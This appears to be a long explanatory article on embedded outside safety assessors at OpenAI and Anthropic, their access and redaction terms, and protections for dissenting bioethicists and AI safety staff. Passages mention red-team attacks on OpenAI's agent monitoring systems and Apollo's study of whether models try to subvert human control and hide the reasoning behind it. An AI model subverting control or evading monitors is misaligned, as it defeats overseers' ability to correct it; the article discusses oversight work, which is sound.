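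METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It can set its own priorities within that run and examine versions of the model saved during it. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on a second test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents. In the first test, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking those systems and, as METR reported in October, found several new weaknesses.

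Apollo Research has the most ambitious task. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months finding out whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control. The team will check whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them.

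Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review the tests OpenAI uses to catch deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) says the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further request, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

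Goodfire's work differs in that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their training. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work, and mentioned a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's help may well make the models safer, but a supplier is badly placed to judge a product it helps build.

The table compares the October terms at Anthropic with Apollo's and Transluce's terms at OpenAI, and with an earlier METR assessment of Anthropic whose results appeared in November.

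| | METR at Anthropic, August to October | METR at Anthropic, October terms | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | About two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
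| What the company can redact | Any non-public information | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor can say about redactions | That they happened, and whether findings depended on them | Also whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they affected its conclusions |

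### The clauses that limit OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI's restrictions go further than the usual protection of secrets. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. Companies keep their strongest systems in-house for months, so these results may matter most. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will instead receive the complete report. Unlike the public, the committee can act on the report, but it belongs to the organisation under review.

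The other restriction is that Apollo cannot publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A rule against publishing unconfirmed remarks is reasonable, since employees may be mistaken or know only part of a story, but it also gives OpenAI a way to keep a true but inconvenient remark out of the report.

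Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who contacts them, unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots" and complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An assessor that sees only what it requests may not know what to ask for, just as McGee had not known to ask about cloned animals.

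OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who runs the programme, wrote that OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's reply and Ahmad's statement can both be true even if the access falls well short of what Altman promised.

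In early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), which reported that the group might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. If Apollo's report is inconclusive, OpenAI could truthfully say that outsiders had looked and found no proof of subversion, and a hurried reader would take that to mean the models are safe.

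OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Delay makes sense when a report describes a security hole, because the company needs time to fix it before attackers read about it. Delay does more harm when the report bears on whether to release a model, since the model may be in use before anyone outside has read the warning. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) provides for disclosure periods and for assessors to declare conflicts of interest and observe cooling-off periods.

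OpenAI reviews and approves each Transluce staff member who comes on site. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate grounds, but a company could probably use one of them to keep out a known critic.

None of the assessors has a right to stay. Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks and Apollo's after four months, and OpenAI decides how much access to offer next time. Anthropic describes its arrangement as ongoing, but no law obliges it to continue. In an earlier exercise, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies approved what METR could disclose and could leave silently, so they had little to fear from a bad result. The October terms are better in this respect, because Anthropic named METR publicly and people would notice if the team left.

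### What METR found at Anthropic

Two documents about Anthropic that METR published on 5 November are the best evidence so far of what an assessor with deep access can achieve. In one, METR measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors could make progress faster than anyone can check it.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests but was more open than METR expected, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, so it relied on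 Anthropic's measurements of them.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the team shared this view. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up, but called this estimate very uncertain.

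Part of the case rests on an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models.

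Access gave METR information that it could not have obtained by testing released models. METR learned when each unreleased model became available to Anthropic's staff, which let it place those models on the same timeline as the public ones. It also saw informal Slack polls in which employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, since people can feel much faster while their experiments still wait for computing power. It could compare the staff's impressions with the company's results only because it had access to both.

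### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR's other publication reviewed part of the risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. Anthropic publicly said that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, but less than double. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR also read. Its central estimate there was a factor of just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true overall figure exceeded 2. METR used one of Anthropic's own indicators to calculate an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

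The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is supposed to give early warning of dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report. In a review published in May, METR (2026) accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It published both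 its original review and a second one that took account of Anthropic's planned changes.

These are real disagreements, and Anthropic let METR publish them, including the embarrassing gap between its public and private estimates. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion both times. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded assessor concludes that a company should not use a model it has already built. Johnson & Johnson's perfect record of following its committee had the same weakness.

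### The redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by warning that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and thought readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

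Both November publications state that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, so METR produced them under much broader redaction terms than the narrow ones Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. This may be because METR began the assessment in August, before Amodei's pledge and two months before the October announcement, and the two sides had probably agreed the rules by then.

The November reports therefore don't show how well the October terms work. The first report that METR writes entirely under those terms would be a fair test. Anthropic may still be able to remove a good deal, because it lists computing power and training among the subjects too commercially sensitive to share. How much of the November evidence the public could have seen under the October terms depends on whether the narrow categories cover figures on these subjects.

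METR has worked under both better and worse conditions. Its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 left out parts of some reasoning transcripts and details of a checklist, but Lucas Sato of METR said that none of this affected the conclusions. In June 2026, METR warned readers of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of the conclusions. Such a power can influence a report even if the company never uses it, because the assessor knows about it while writing. Anthropic's control over evidence threatened METR's independence less than control over conclusions would have, but it gave outsiders less reason to believe METR's conclusions.

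The right to criticise a redaction is also new. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February report, noted that the report depended heavily on unpublished evidence and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Under the October terms, METR can say if it thinks a redaction is unjustified. Anthropic would then have to defend the decision in public, which should discourage it from hiding material merely because it is embarrassing.

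### Evidence or verdicts

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has argued that AI companies should publish their evidence and not only their verdicts. In August, for example, Anthropic judged that it had not crossed its threshold, while METR's reviewers thought it plausible that it had. Cotra read METR's report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Reasonable people can disagree about this, partly because the word "dramatic" in the threshold is vague. If Anthropic had published only its verdict, outsiders would not have known that the verdict was open to dispute.

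Verdicts also lose their qualifications when others report them. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. AP's sentence fairly summarized the main estimate but omitted that speedups of 1.3 and 3 times were also possible, and that the estimate applied to well-specified tasks.

The companies have a serious reason for secrecy. Anthropic said its redactions were aimed at confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he made the same argument and added that the details were commercially sensitive. The concern matters to anyone who worries that AI is advancing too quickly, because the best evidence that a method speeds up research may also show others how to use it.

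The safety and commercial reasons for redaction apply to the same facts, so outsiders cannot tell which reason led to a particular redaction. The people making the decision may not be able to tell either. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but preferred a censored report to none, and thought Congress should ask for the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

The company could release more of the report without helping competitors much. It could agree to publish the redacted evidence after a fixed period, perhaps a year, when rivals would probably have found the same methods themselves. A second assessor could read the complete report and say whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Or the company could send the report to a public agency with its own experts and a duty of confidentiality. The public would still have to trust someone, but not only the organisation the company had invited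 in.

### Gyges's case against METR

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, had objected to the whole idea before Anthropic published its terms. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has no power that Anthropic could not take away.

On the first charge, Gyges could quote METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to give up the audit. The essay also describes a long chain of connections between METR's donors and Anthropic. Elliott had made a similar point about ethicists and their clients. Such ties are hard to avoid in a young field, where the people who understand the technology well enough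 to assess it have often worked or studied with the people who build it.

Gyges goes further and accuses Amodei of trying to sabotage regulation, but the ties are not evidence of that. METR's reviews also count against the claim that it was never meaningfully independent, since an organisation that only wanted to please Anthropic would hardly have pointed out a miscounted survey answer or published a figure of 1.97. A sceptic could reply that small criticisms carry little risk and make the eventual agreement look more convincing. The published record won't settle this until METR and Anthropic disagree about something with high stakes.

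The complaint about staffing is easier to judge. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people most of a quarter to answer essentially one question, with a wide range of uncertainty. Six people can investigate a few such questions a year, but they cannot watch everything Anthropic does, so it matters a great deal that METR chooses what they examine. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it may be able to hire more people, though experienced ones are scarce.

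Gyges was right that Anthropic can end the arrangement. METR's staff know that the company could ask them to leave after a harsh report, and that they would then lose access to information they cannot get elsewhere. This could make them cautious, like Healy's would-be colleagues in Toronto, without anyone threatening them. Expelling its best-known critic would harm Anthropic, particularly after it promised not to veto that critic's reports, but the harm would be smallest when the public was focused on something else.

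### How far METR resembles a bank examiner

Amodei and Anthropic have both compared embedded assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits as far as access goes. Bank examiners work alongside staff, read internal records and get to know the business over years, as METR would need to do at Anthropic.

American bank examiners work for public agencies, and federal law gives them the authority to inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The agencies can order a bank to change its practices, fine it, or remove its managers. A bank cannot ask for different examiners or make them leave. By contrast, METR can ask Anthropic for a document and, if Anthropic refuses, tell the public.

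Secrecy also weakens METR more than it weakens bank examiners. Examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential, and banks may not publish them without permission. Depositors accept this because an examiner who finds a serious problem can make the bank fix it. METR cannot make Anthropic fix anything, so its influence depends on what it can persuade outsiders to believe, and redactions take away much of that influence.

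Statutory power does not guarantee independence, however. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who deferred too readily to the banks they supervised and were slow to press their concerns. They had the legal authority to insist, but working every day among the people they were judging had made them reluctant to use it.

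Embedded assessors at AI companies face the same pressure with less protection. Rotating assessors so that nobody spends many years at one company would help. So would requiring a second team, without daily contact with the company, to review each report before publication, much as the Health Effects Institute does. METR or a rival could adopt such a requirement without anyone's permission. But a contract with a willing company cannot secure for long an assessor's right to enter, see documents and stay after an unfavorable report. Legislators would have to grant that right, as they did for bank examiners.

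## Protection for dissenting bioethicists and researchers

If Anthropic asked METR's six assessors to leave, METR could keep paying them, but a hospital bioethicist or researcher who objects to an employer's conduct usually has no second employer. Medicine and universities have developed several protections for such people. Three long disputes, two in Toronto and one in Minnesota, tested these protections.

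### Five kinds of protection

Tenure is a permanent academic post. A university can dismiss a tenured professor only for a serious reason, such as misconduct, and normally has to prove its case at a hearing. Academic freedom is the broader right of academics to research, teach and publish what they believe to be true, and at many universities to criticise the university itself. University policy or a faculty union contract usually sets out this right, and professors can file a grievance if the university punishes them for an opinion.

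A ban on gag clauses protects researchers before a dispute begins. Companies that sponsor drug trials often want to control what the researchers publish. If a university refuses any contract that would stop a researcher from reporting a risk, the researcher can warn patients without risking a lawsuit for breach of contract.

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to retaliate against staff who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. In the United States, coverage is uneven. Employees of organisations with federal grants have some protection if they report dangers or violations connected with the grant, but staff on a trial funded by a drug company may not, because the trial may involve no federal money. Carl Elliott, interviewed in the Library of Congress' *A Thankless Task* (2020), wanted the law extended to people who report abuses of research subjects. He added that these whistleblowers cannot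 collect the financial rewards that some corporate whistleblowers receive.

| Protection | Who has it | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure | Tenured professors | An attempt to dismiss them | A hearing, and the job if the university cannot prove its case |
| Academic freedom clause | Academics under the policy or union contract, but not always those in affiliated hospitals | Punishment for research, teaching or opinions | A grievance, sometimes decided by an arbitrator |
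| Ban on gag clauses | Researchers at an institution that has adopted one | A sponsor's proposed contract | The institution refuses the clause |
| Professional code | Members of the profession | An ethical conflict at work | Usually none against the employer |
| Whistleblower law | Employees who report the kinds of wrongdoing the law lists | Retaliation after a report | Reinstatement, lost pay or damages, often after a lawsuit |

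### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was testing deferiprone, a drug for patients whose regular transfusions leave dangerous amounts of iron in the body. In April 1993 she and a colleague, Gideon Koren, signed a contract with the drug maker Apotex for a trial comparing deferiprone with the standard treatment. The contract let Apotex control the data until a year after the trial ended. University of Toronto policy allowed this, and the hospital's research ethics board, the Canadian equivalent of an IRB, approved the trial without reading the contract. Apotex also supported a second, longer trial, whose contract had no such clause.

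In early 1996, Olivieri found in the longer trial that the drug was losing its effect in some patients. Apotex disputed the finding and saw no need to tell patients about it, but the ethics board instructed her to tell them. On 24 May 1996, as she prepared to comply, Apotex ended both trials and threatened legal action if she told patients or anyone else. In February 1997, she identified a second and possibly worse risk, that the drug might be scarring patients' livers. She informed patients and regulators despite further threats.

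The fullest account of what followed comes from an independent inquiry commissioned by the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT). A doctors' mutual defence organisation gave Olivieri legal support for the first two years. The university acknowledged its duty to defend her academic freedom but did little beyond asking Apotex to stop. At the time, it was discussing a donation from Apotex that would have been the largest it had ever received. The amount was eventually set at $20 million for the university and $10 million for its hospitals. In 1999 the university's president wrote to Canada's prime minister about drug patent rules at Apotex's request, and later apologised. The university had a clear conflict of interest, whether or not the donation explained its inaction.

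The dispute became public in August 1998, and the hospital commissioned a review from Arnold Naimark of the University of Manitoba. Naimark wrongly concluded that Olivieri had failed to report the second risk to the ethics board. On 6 January 1999, after a separate quarrel over resources, the hospital removed her as director of her programme. It also ordered her and three supporters not to discuss their concerns publicly.

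This time the university, CAUT, the faculty association and scientists from abroad intervened. On 25 January the hospital signed an agreement that restored her authority over patients' care and research, affirmed the academic freedom of university faculty who worked there, and promised financial support if Apotex sued her.

The dispute continued, partly because of Koren, whose research Apotex was still funding. Koren had sent journalists and colleagues anonymous letters disparaging Olivieri and her supporters. He denied it for months, until Olivieri and her supporters produced DNA evidence. The hospital and the university disciplined him in April 2000. Two weeks later the hospital announced that new allegations against Olivieri, based partly on Koren's testimony, were being referred to Ontario's medical licensing body.

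The inquiry took two years and reported in October 2001. It found that Apotex should not have tried to silence Olivieri, that the hospital and the university should have supported her, and that the allegations against her were wrong. It also criticised her and Koren for signing the confidentiality clause. Apotex maintained throughout that the dispute was a scientific disagreement. The inquiry answered that a researcher with reasonable grounds to suspect a risk must tell the patients even if others disagree, because patients who aren't told are not giving informed consent. This duty applies whether or not Olivieri was right about deferiprone, which American regulators approved for some patients in 2011.

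The licensing body cleared Olivieri in December 2001. Thompson, Baird and Downie's *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* reviewed decisions that three independent bodies had issued since October and discussed her exoneration. She and her supporters settled with the hospital and the university in late 2002, more than six years after the first threat. She and Apotex settled in 2004 but were still arguing in court in 2007 over whether that settlement was binding.

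### David Healy's withdrawn job offer

During the inquiry, another hospital affiliated with the University of Toronto became involved in a dispute over academic freedom. In 2000 the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health offered a post to David Healy, whose article on antidepressants had preceded Eli Lilly's withdrawal of its gift to the Hastings Center. Healy was to run the centre's mood and anxiety disorders programme and become a professor at the university.

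On 30 November 2000 Healy gave a lecture in Toronto that criticised the drug industry and warned that antidepressants such as Prozac could lead some patients to suicide. About a week later the centre withdrew the offer by email, saying that his approach was incompatible with its goals. The centre had received money from Lilly but denied that any company had influenced the decision. An employer can reasonably refuse to let someone run a clinic if they disagree with its doctors about a common treatment. But Healy had already published his views when the centre made the offer.

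Tenure could not protect Healy because he had not yet started the job. In September 2001 an international group of scientists, including two Nobel laureates, protested to the university, and Healy sued. The parties settled in April 2002, about seventeen months after the lecture. The university made him a visiting professor, and he accepted assurances from the university and the centre that drug companies had played no part in the decision. Because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether academic freedom covers someone who has been promised a job.

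### Why bioethicists did not defend Olivieri

In *The Olivieri debacle* (2004), Françoise Baylis, a bioethicist at Dalhousie University, asked why the hospital, the university and Canada's bioethicists had not rallied around Olivieri. She had first described them doing so, then told readers she had invented that part. The University of Toronto's Joint Centre for Bioethics took no public position, and its director declined to meet the CAUT inquiry. According to Baylis, the only trained bioethicist known to have taken up Olivieri's cause was Arthur Schafer of the University of Manitoba, who spoke at news conferences and helped raise money for legal bills.

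Baylis included herself in the criticism. In November 1998, she and her colleagues at Dalhousie wrote to the hospital and the university to ask how they protected bioethicists who spoke out. The replies were brief and mostly referred them to policy documents. She and her colleagues eventually let the matter drop, which she came to regard as a mistake.

She suggested several possible reasons for the silence, including fear of lawsuits, public attacks and damage to careers in a small field. Few bioethicists had tenure, so some may have feared for their jobs. But job insecurity can't fully explain the silence, because senior professors kept quiet too.

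Others could see what might happen to them if they spoke up. Four of Olivieri's scientific colleagues, Helen Chan, John Dick, Peter Durie and Brenda Gallie, had defended her right to present her findings, without claiming to know whether the findings were correct. They had to pay lawyers, and colleagues shunned them. Dick fell ill during the dispute, though nobody can prove that the dispute caused his illness, and he was reluctant to bring new staff into such a workplace. His team had just discovered a new class of blood stem cell, but other laboratories continued the work.

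The hospital's junior bioethicist, Mary Rowell, had warned its managers in August 1998 that their unresponsiveness was causing dismay. According to Baylis, the hospital had failed to support Rowell, who felt she had to leave. Rowell disputed this. She said that she had always backed Olivieri publicly, that she left because she was offered a challenging position elsewhere, and that the problem was less silence than other people's failure to listen.

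Savulescu (2004), in *Editor's note*, saw some value in heroism but thought the lesson of the affair was that bioethicists should work together and that their societies should help make policy. Baylis's experience suggests that they were far from doing this. In 1997 she proposed a session on the case at the Canadian Bioethics Society's annual meeting, but the organisers did not take up the idea.

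The inquiry found that the hospital lacked an effective grievance procedure for its medical and scientific staff. Its more practical remedy was for universities and their hospitals to provide grievance and arbitration procedures for everyone with an academic appointment, and it specifically named bioethicists. Such procedures would have let a bioethicist in Rowell's position take a complaint to someone other than the managers she was complaining about, though she would still have needed the courage to make it.

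### Carl Elliott and the death of Dan Markingson

Dan Markingson, a young man with schizophrenia, killed himself in May 2004, six months after enrolling in an industry-funded drug trial at the University of Minnesota. Stephen Olson, the psychiatrist who ran the trial, was also treating him. Markingson's mother, Mary Weiss, had repeatedly tried to persuade the clinicians that the trial was bad for him.

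Elliott, who taught at the same university, learned of the case from a newspaper investigation in 2008 and wrote about it in *Mother Jones* in 2010. That November, eight professors asked the regents, the university's governing board, for an independent investigation, which the board refused on 7 February 2011. Seventeen days later, the university's chief lawyer, Mark Rotenberg, asked faculty representatives what their role was in dealing with "factually incorrect attacks" on research, according to a critic's timeline in the Star Tribune's *University of Minnesota General Counsel*.

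Alice Dreger, a bioethicist who had collaborated with Elliott, reported what happened next in The Hastings Center's *Freedom's Just Another Word for . . . Restriction?* (2011). The faculty's committee on academic freedom and tenure took up the question in April, using Elliott's activities as the example. Rotenberg argued that the faculty should care about attacks that deter controversial research. Several professors came to the next meeting to object, and one pointed out that the question assumed Elliott had his facts wrong. Dreger asked Rotenberg what the errors were and got no answer.

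Elliott's methods were confrontational. The Star Tribune's *Univ. of Minnesota bioethicist tests limits of academic freedom* (2015) describes requests for thousands of documents, an appeal to donors to stop giving, a protest with an empty coffin, and a blog post that placed the university's mascot among pictures of serial killers. University officials replied that several investigations had found no evidence that anyone had coerced Markingson or treated him improperly. Elliott countered that only the Food and Drug Administration had examined the trial itself, and that the agency's conclusion was flawed. The two psychiatrists felt under siege, and a junior colleague said he now avoided research for fear of ending up in the news.

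In December 2013 the Faculty Senate passed a resolution that led the university to bring in a panel of outside experts. In August 2014 the dean of the medical school reprimanded Elliott for "significant acts of unprofessional conduct". The university had accused him of using a forged letter in a talk, and he had refused to retract it because he did not believe it was forged. He appealed.

The outside panel and the state's legislative auditor both reported in early 2015. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Protections for Human Subjects in Research Studies at the University of Minnesota* (2016), a follow-up, repeats the main findings. Olson had recruited Markingson when Markingson was "extraordinarily vulnerable" and faced commitment to a state hospital if he did not cooperate. The auditor questioned whether Markingson could give informed consent, and whether Olson should have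 been both his doctor and the head of the trial. University leaders had dismissed calls to re-examine the case by making misleading statements about past reviews. The auditor did not endorse all of Elliott's allegations. KSL's *Audit* (2015) reported that the auditor thought it impossible to know whether the trial had led to the suicide, and that Olson told legislators Markingson had wanted to take part.

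The university suspended recruitment into its psychiatric drug trials and drew up a reform plan, which it expected to cost about $5.5 million initially and then $2.4 million a year. It stopped researchers from recruiting patients during an emergency psychiatric hold. Olson was suspended from clinical research, and the department's chairman stepped down, according to the Star Tribune's *Legislative auditor* (2016). The state also passed a law requiring outside oversight of the department's drug trials. The university had opposed the bill, although *U of Minnesota fights bill giving state oversight of psych research* (2016) reports that a nurse on its own IRB spoke in favour of it.

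Tenure protected Elliott's job, which he admitted he would probably have lost without it. He still received the reprimand, and his colleagues would not talk to him. He came to dread his office and worked mostly in coffee shops. Lantos, a blogger, quotes Elliott's 2024 book on the "ominous threats, bitter arguments, formal complaints about my behavior". According to a review of the book in Law & Liberty, Elliott felt that his colleagues despised him even more after the auditor's report vindicated him. MPR News (2024) introduced him as a professor of philosophy who had previously taught bioethics in the medical school.

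### The code for ethics consultants

Most ethicists who advise hospitals on individual patients lack even Elliott's protection. Their main professional guidance in the United States is the *Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibilities for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*, which the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities issued in 2014. Under the code, consultants must not endorse practices they believe violate accepted ethical standards. They should be open about whom they report to and who funds their work.

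The code also acknowledges that consultants may be reluctant to disagree with powerful people at the institution that employs them. It recommends that they avoid such conflicts of interest, disclose them, or hand the case to someone else. These are reasonable steps for a single case, but a hospital's only ethicist has nobody to hand it to, and disclosing a fear of dismissal does not make dismissal less likely. The code lists moral courage among the qualities consultants should cultivate, but it places no duty on the hospital and provides no remedy for a consultant whom the hospital punishes.

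A professional society can still help by defending its members publicly. Dreger recalls that in 2009 the board of the American society objected to false descriptions of two bioethicists in the national press. That case was easier than Elliott's because the society did not have to confront an employer.

It is hard to say how often ethics consultants face retaliation, because the best survey evidence concerns the people who request consultations. In a 2008 study, Marion Danis and colleagues surveyed nurses and social workers in four American states. Among the roughly 600 who had access to an ethics consultation service, about 3 percent said they had suffered retaliation for seeking a consultation, and 9 percent had seen it happen to a colleague. Another 30 percent had no experience of it but considered it a realistic fear. However, those who feared retaliation were not clearly less likely to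 ask for help.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable survey of the consultants. Munro Heesters and Eberl (2026) mention cuts to clinical ethics programmes in *Advocates, Activists, Architects of Moral Space?*, in their introduction to a collection of essays. In one of the essays, Nada Salem, a recent graduate, complains that bioethicists rarely speak truth to power and that students notice. Cuts could make consultants more cautious, but neither piece offers evidence of how many have kept quiet to save their jobs.

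### Keeping a job and being heard

Olivieri's patients learned of the risks because she told them, even though neither her hospital nor her university was protecting her effectively at the time. The ethics board's instruction gave her a clear duty, and the defence organisation's lawyers made it less ruinous to carry out. The hospital promised to support her more than two and a half years after the first threat, which was valuable to her but came after the patients had been told.

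Elliott's job was much safer than Olivieri's, yet the university's leaders resisted his main demand for years. They found the auditor, who worked for the state legislature, harder to dismiss than a professor with a blog. Tenure gave Elliott time to find allies, but without the faculty's resolution and Weiss's persistence, he might have kept criticizing the university from a well-paid job without changing it. Elliott told the Library of Congress that whistleblowers need open support from friends and colleagues, which no law can provide.

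Compensating dissenters afterwards does even less to get them heard. Healy's settlement gave him a title and ended the lawsuit, but the clinic never got the critic it had tried to hire. Having to pay may deter some employers, though probably not one that thinks a settlement will cost less than the criticism would.

In 2001 the University of Toronto and its affiliated hospitals announced the most useful reform to come out of the case. They would no longer sign contracts with confidentiality clauses that could stop researchers from disclosing risks. The CAUT inquiry wanted every university and public research funder to adopt the same rule, because otherwise companies could take their trials to more lenient institutions. Such a rule would not have stopped Apotex from ending the trials or cutting off the drug, but it would have removed the clause that gave the company a contractual basis for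 demanding silence.

Tenure also protects researchers before a dispute begins, but it covers fewer people than a ban on gag clauses and has become less secure. Klein's *The Law of Tenure in the Era of Trump* describes how Republican-controlled states have pursued laws since 2015 to weaken or end it. A ban on gag clauses covers junior researchers as fully as professors, without requiring either to win a dispute with their employer first.

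## Protection for dissenting safety staff at AI companies

Safety researchers at AI companies don't have tenure, and few belong to a union. Many work in California, where employment is at will by default, so an employer can dismiss someone at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Researchers who are dismissed can lose valuable shares as well as their salary.

### Google in 2020 and OpenAI in 2024

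Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team. In late 2020 managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. She also emailed colleagues to criticise the company's record on diversity. On 2 December Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said the paper ignored relevant research. More than 2,600 employees signed a protest.

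Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had reportedly been searching her work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential documents out of its systems. Dismissals like this are hard to judge from outside, because a dissenter who copies documents to prove a complaint may have broken a security rule, and the employer may also have welcomed a reason to dismiss them.

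In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

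Sam Altman said he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days the company dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promise. Sayidali and colleagues credit press coverage for this, since the law offered Kokotajlo little help. The threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, because nobody deciding whether to sign could be sure the company wouldn't.

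In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

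OpenAI had already had one dispute about sharing information with outsiders. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its team for controlling future AI, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent some time on safety work. Aschenbrenner later said his alleged leak was a document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing the sensitive part. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his dismissal.

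### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and was the technical contact for METR when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment and was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

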